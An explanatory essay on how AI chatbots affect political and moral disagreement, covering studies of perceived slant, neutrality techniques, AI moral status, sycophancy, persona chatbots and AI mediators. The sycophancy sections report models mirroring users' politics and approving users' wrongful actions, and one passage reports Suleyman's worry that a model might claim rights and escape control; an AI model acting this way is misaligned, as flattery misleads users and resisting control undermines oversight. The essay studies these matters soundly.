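Partisans often see bias in a fair answer, so complaints from one side are weak evidence of a slant. In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall therefore asked more than 10,000 Americans of all political views to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats thought most of the models leaned left, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. People saw less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral.

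*Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* compares 31 models with American voters, legislators and judges, and finds that the models' overall leaning looks small only because extreme views on some topics offset extreme views on others. A chatbot that was far to the left on abortion and far to the right on policing would count as a centrist, even though almost everybody would object to some of its views.

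Nobody seems to have measured whether contested chatbot defaults make citizens more hostile to one another. People who dislike a chatbot's answers can switch to a rival, which may calm the dispute over its defaults. But if each side chooses a chatbot that shares its slant, their views can move further apart while the national average stays the same.

### Whether a chatbot can be neutral

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that making a chatbot refuse to discuss abortion, even to stay out of the dispute, favours whichever side is already stronger. A woman in a strongly anti-abortion town who gets a refusal is left with the views of the people around her. Refusing can also keep people from learning their legal rights. A chatbot can seem to take sides even when it only states a fact, for example by giving the current figure when asked how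 much to spend on schools.

They also argue that no position on the political spectrum is neutral, because moderate views are political too. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people rank below religious truth or justice.

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. For a chatbot, these would mean applying the same rules to every viewpoint, having a developer who does not intend to favour anyone, and leaving no side better off. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), Rawls thought that the three could not all be achieved at once, and that neutrality of effect was impossible because any institution benefits some sides in society more than others. Trump's order requires only neutrality of aim, so it does not help a citizen who objects to a chatbot's effect on voters, whatever its developer intended.

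Neutrality can nevertheless be a matter of degree, as the philosopher Joseph Raz pointed out. Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate it, each with a cost. Here is how a chatbot might apply them to a question about the morality of abortion:

| Technique | Response | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer | Unhelpful, and may withhold important information |
| Avoidance | Describes the current law | May seem to endorse the law |
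| Reasonable pluralism | Sets out every reasonable view | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Gives a one-sided answer and labels it as one-sided | The answer may still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | Answers everyone alike, whatever it knows about them | Users cannot get the approach they prefer |
| Reflective neutrality | Shares each user's leaning | Does not treat all viewpoints impartially |
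| System transparency | Has a leaning that its developer declares | The leaning remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | Has a leaning, but other chatbots have different ones | Users may find the differences hard to interpret |

Some of these techniques contradict one another. Uniform neutrality requires the same answer for everyone, while reflective neutrality requires different answers, so two companies could do opposite things and both call themselves neutral. Timoneda found that GPT tends to agree with everyone about abortion, which resembles reflective neutrality. Uniform neutrality is also not enough on its own, because a chatbot that gave every user the same argument against abortion would satisfy it.

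For most contested moral questions, reasonable pluralism combined with uniform neutrality seems the best compromise. It gives people arguments they can check and answers they can compare with a neighbour's. But it only shifts the dispute to which views count as reasonable. Someone who believes that abortion is murder is unlikely to accept that the opposite view is reasonable. Giving weak views equal space can also make them look more credible than they are.

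### The moral status of AI systems

AI also raises questions that existing values do not clearly settle. One is whether an AI system has moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake, as an animal's do. People who agree that needless suffering is wrong can still disagree about whether a chatbot can suffer. Some think only a creature with a soul or a living body could have any experiences.

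In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that the ban covers only extreme cases, in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Users may still lose their temper, write dark fiction or test the models. According to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*, the ban applies from 12 November, and Anthropic will enforce it mainly by letting Claude end the conversation. When Anthropic first gave some models this ability in 2025, it said it was highly uncertain about Claude's moral status and wanted low-cost precautions in case Claude's welfare matters.

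Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had attacked this approach a month before the ban. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) asserts that AI systems feel nothing and objects to Anthropic training Claude on a constitution that calls Claude's moral status uncertain. He argues that a system trained to think it may be conscious could act as though it were entitled to freedoms and rights, and that people might then be unable to control it. Quoted in *If this is how AI is developed* (Tom's Guide), he says he would keep speculation about a model's inner life out of its training and publish that speculation separately for public review.

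Part of this disagreement is factual. In a post on X in November, quoted in Business Today's *Stop AI development if…*, Suleyman said he would change his mind if evidence of consciousness emerged, and that anyone with such evidence should disclose it immediately. But a chatbot's own words are poor evidence. A model will probably discuss its inner life if it was trained on a document that treats its consciousness as an open question, and deny having one if it was trained to do so.

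A developer therefore also controls how its model describes itself by default. The L.A. Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026) reports Suleyman's complaint that what Claude writes about its inner life spreads a belief in AI consciousness among millions of users. If he is right, Microsoft could spread the opposite belief through its own models.

The rest of the disagreement is about values, and it would remain even if researchers proved that a new model was conscious. Suleyman would then want all AI development to stop until developers could "design out those properties", because he thinks they have no right to bring a new species of conscious beings into the world. Someone who believed that such a being could have a good life might want to protect it, or even to create more like it.

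The philosopher Jonathan Birch predicted in 2024 that disagreement over whether AI can suffer would cause "social ruptures". People who believe it can would see their opponents as exploiting beings that suffer, and their opponents would think them deluded. He compared the likely divisions with those over the treatment of animals, which vary between countries and religions.

Opinion surveys so far show a lot of uncertainty but not two hostile camps. In 2024, Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues surveyed 838 Americans and 582 AI researchers. The median member of the public put the chance that an AI system with subjective experience already existed at 5%, and the chance that one would exist by 2034 at 30%. The researchers' medians were 1% and 25%. In both groups, more people supported than opposed welfare protections for such systems, but support was far lower than for protecting animals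 or the environment. Both groups were divided over whether anyone should create such systems.

Uncertain opinions can change quickly once political parties take them up, as American views on homosexuality did. For now, Anthropic's ban on cruelty to Claude places little burden on anyone. Even a person who is sure that Claude feels nothing could support it because cruelty makes people callous, which was Immanuel Kant's reason for being kind to animals. People who think chatbots are mere tools would find it much harder to accept that a chatbot has a right not to be deleted.

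### Assistants that agree with everyone

A chatbot can also avoid a quarrel by telling each side what it wants to hear. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* (Soares, de Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics, written in Portuguese. The models rated their agreement with each statement from −2 to +2. A pair's score was the rating of the right-wing statement minus the rating of the left-wing one, so it ran from −4 (fully left) to +4 (fully right).

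Without any information about the user, all 21 models except Grok 4.1 scored left of zero. When the researchers told the models that the user identified with the left or the right, every model moved towards the user. With a right-wing user, most crossed from the left side of the scale to the right. These shifts were often larger than the differences between companies' models. For many users, the political slant of a chatbot's answers may therefore depend more on what it has been told about them than on which chatbot they choose.

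The models shifted most on the economy and public security, and least on corruption and democratic institutions, perhaps because their developers had trained them to be more careful about those two topics. Larger models did not shift more or less than smaller ones.

A small shift does not prove that a model resists flattering users. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B shifted the least, but it agreed with over 90% of the statements, whoever the user was. It seems to have agreed with both sides, which kept its score near the middle.

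The models' starting positions are also less certain than their shifts, because AI models wrote the statements, and Soares and colleagues acknowledge that the right-wing ones may have been harder to agree with. Telling a model the user's politics in one sentence is artificial, although a chatbot can learn them in ordinary use. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026) reports that the context that builds up over long conversations can cause a model to start mirroring its user's views.

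More importantly, the study measured the models' answers, not their effect on people. Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam, cited in Yıldırım's *Yapay zeka modelleri kullanıcıların siyasi görüşlerine göre yanıtlarını değiştirebiliyor* (2026), warns against assuming that chatbots always polarise people, since they may help users consider other views in some conditions.

### What flattery does to people

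*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined private quarrels and found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from an internet forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. One writer had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called the writer's intention "commendable", while the top-voted human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home.

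In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI made participants surer that they were right and up to 28% less willing to repair a conflict, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. If both partners in a marriage consulted such a chatbot, each might expect the other to apologize.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,285 people who discussed political topics with chatbots. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and chatbots that challenged them did the opposite. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the challenging ones as highly biased. A developer that relied on users to report slant would therefore hear mostly about answers they disagreed with.

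Flattery can strengthen a mistaken belief without any false statement. In a classic puzzle, people are told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a rule and have to discover it. Someone who guesses "even numbers" and is then shown 8, 10, 12 as another example becomes more confident. But the actual rule is "increasing numbers", and the example 1, 2, 3 would have revealed the mistake. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that an ordinary chatbot had the same effect as such confirming examples, making people more certain without bringing them closer to the truth.

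Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that sycophantic chatbots brought opposed groups closer together, contrary to what the evidence above suggests. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how much money to give a stranger, how much to save, and how much of a contest winner's prize to hand to the loser when the win might have been luck. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. Some chatbots had normal instructions, while others were also told to help people feel confident in their leaning.

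The researchers measured the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions, in standard deviations:

| Condition | Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the person's leaning | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| Extra-sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by about a fifth, even though it flattered people and favoured their side. Making it more sycophantic removed nearly all of this effect, so sycophancy did influence people. Of the 249 experts the researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to widen the gap.

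Conlon and Schwardmann think the narrowing happened because people learned new information. People who lean one way have often overlooked arguments for the other, so even a few counterarguments may tell them something new. Talking to the ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer, which random changes of mind would not have done.

The experiments conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared flattering chatbots with ones told not to flatter, rather than with no chatbot. Rathje and colleagues found that models instructed to be sycophantic affected political attitudes but standard models did not, according to Conlon and Schwardmann. Both teams also found that which arguments the chatbots presented mattered more than their compliments. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, one-sided facts made people more extreme, while validation mainly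 made the conversation more enjoyable.

So an ordinary assistant probably does not make people disagree more about everyday decisions, although it may leave both sides of a quarrel feeling wronged. It is less clear whether it divides people over politics. Most of the 30 decisions were about money, and none involved loyalty to a party or religion. The effect was about the same for moral and other decisions, but choosing how much to give a stranger is not much like debating abortion.

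Competition for users could still make assistants more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann found no such trend among 54 other models, and their participants liked the extra-sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary one, which suggests that people want agreement only up to a point. But adding one instruction was enough to cancel the narrowing, so an operator who wanted to keep users divided could easily do so.

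Chatbots may also divide people less than social media does. Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026) summarises an argument by the *Financial Times*' data editor that AI draws people towards expert opinion and the mainstream, whereas social media draws them to the fringes. Social media companies reward attention and can blame users for what they post, while AI companies are responsible for their systems' mistakes and sell to customers who usually want correct information. The pull towards expert opinion should reduce conflict over questions such as vaccine safety, but on moral questions, people outside the mainstream may see it as pressure to conform.

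### Chatbots that defy party stereotypes

People usually expect members of the other party to disagree with them, so meeting one who does teaches them little. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss a political issue of their choice with a chatbot. The researchers randomly chose whether the chatbot spoke as a member of the participant's own party or the other party, and whether it agreed or disagreed with the participant.

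Before the conversation, participants felt on average 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other. The researchers compared results with the expected case, an agreeing chatbot from the participant's own party. Compared with that chatbot, an agreeing chatbot from the other party reduced the gap in warmth by 5.3 points, mostly by making participants warmer towards that party. It also made them see the other party's position on the issue as much closer to their own.

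A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed with them reduced the gap by 3.1 points, mainly because people felt less warmly towards their own side. This counts as less affective polarisation, but it is weak evidence of reconciliation.

Participants' own views on the issue did not change. Similarly, re-ranking hostile posts on X changed how people felt about their opponents without any argument over policy. When 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again at least four weeks later, all but one of the effects had gone. People who had met a member of their own party who disagreed with them still felt further from that party on the issue.

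The study had no group that went without a conversation, so some of the difference may come from the own-party chatbot that agreed with people, which could have made them more partisan. That would be worrying in itself, since most political talk takes place among people who already agree. People also enjoyed the surprising conversations less, so they would probably not seek them out.

### Disagreements that facts can settle

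AI can end some disagreements by informing people. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Whether the American government planned the attacks of 11 September is a question of fact, and so are many of the questions inside political disputes. Answering them can shrink a dispute without ending it:

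| Dispute | A factual question | What people may still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Do immigrants lower local wages? | How much a country owes to foreigners |
| Abortion | When can a foetus feel pain? | Whether a foetus that feels nothing has a right to life |
| Cruelty to chatbots | Can a chatbot suffer? | How much its suffering would count against human interests |

Most people who oppose immigration because they think it lowers wages would presumably drop their opposition if they became convinced that it doesn't. People who oppose it to preserve a national culture would have no reason to change their minds. An assistant that gives both groups wage figures helps the first but may seem to the second to be dodging the issue.

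Agreement on facts can expose a value conflict. Two neighbours who disagree about a proposed homeless shelter may each blame the other's ignorance about crime, and remain friendly. Once both know that the shelter would not raise crime, the one who still objects has to admit to caring more about the view from the window than about housing homeless people. Conflicts like this call for compromise or a procedure that both sides accept.

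### AI as a mediator

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator for such cases and described it in *Science* in 2024. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought free and equal discussion could produce agreement. It works in the following steps.

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
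2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to choose one.
4. The members criticise the chosen statement, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

In tests with more than 5,000 British participants, people preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements reflected the majority view but also gave weight to the minority's criticisms.

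This is some of the best evidence that AI can ease disagreements, but everyone may endorse a statement because it is vague. Supporters and opponents of abortion rights could all sign a sentence about the dignity of women and the value of life, then vote as before. Such a statement would still help if it included a policy that both sides wanted for their own reasons, such as more support for poor mothers.

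AI can also improve a conversation without bringing people closer to agreement. In an experiment published in 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired Americans who disagreed about gun control and gave some of them an AI assistant that suggested more tactful ways to phrase their messages. The partners of people who used the assistant found the conversation better and became more willing to respect the other side's right to its views. Participants' positions on gun control changed little, as the researchers intended.

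However, whoever runs an AI mediator gains a new kind of influence. They can choose which questions it asks the group and which drafts it considers, and a slightly slanted statement will look like the group's own. Users in the experiments on AI writing assistants rarely noticed such slants. Both sides of a bitter dispute would probably accept an AI mediator only if they could inspect it or had chosen it together.

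### Public input into a model's rules

Companies can also invite the public to help write the rules their models follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a small model on the results. Roughly half of the public's principles matched ideas in the constitution Anthropic's staff had written, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity. The model performed about as well as one trained on the staff's version and showed less social bias in tests.

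In 2025, OpenAI compared the views of over 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec and changed some of the rules in response. In 2026, Microsoft opened a public consultation on its code of conduct for models. According to Tom's Guide, one of the draft's main points is that people matter more than AI. The consultation could give the public a say in the dispute between Suleyman and Anthropic, although Microsoft already takes a side in the draft.

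Public input makes a default more legitimate, because people have more reason to accept the result of a fair vote they lost than a company's decision they dislike. It is less useful on the questions that divide people most. The voters in Anthropic's exercise fell into two groups, and the organisers kept principles that both groups supported. They left out a principle that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither had support from both groups. The model still has to answer questions on which these values conflict, such as whether a government may make vaccination compulsory, and the developer again has to decide how it should answer them.
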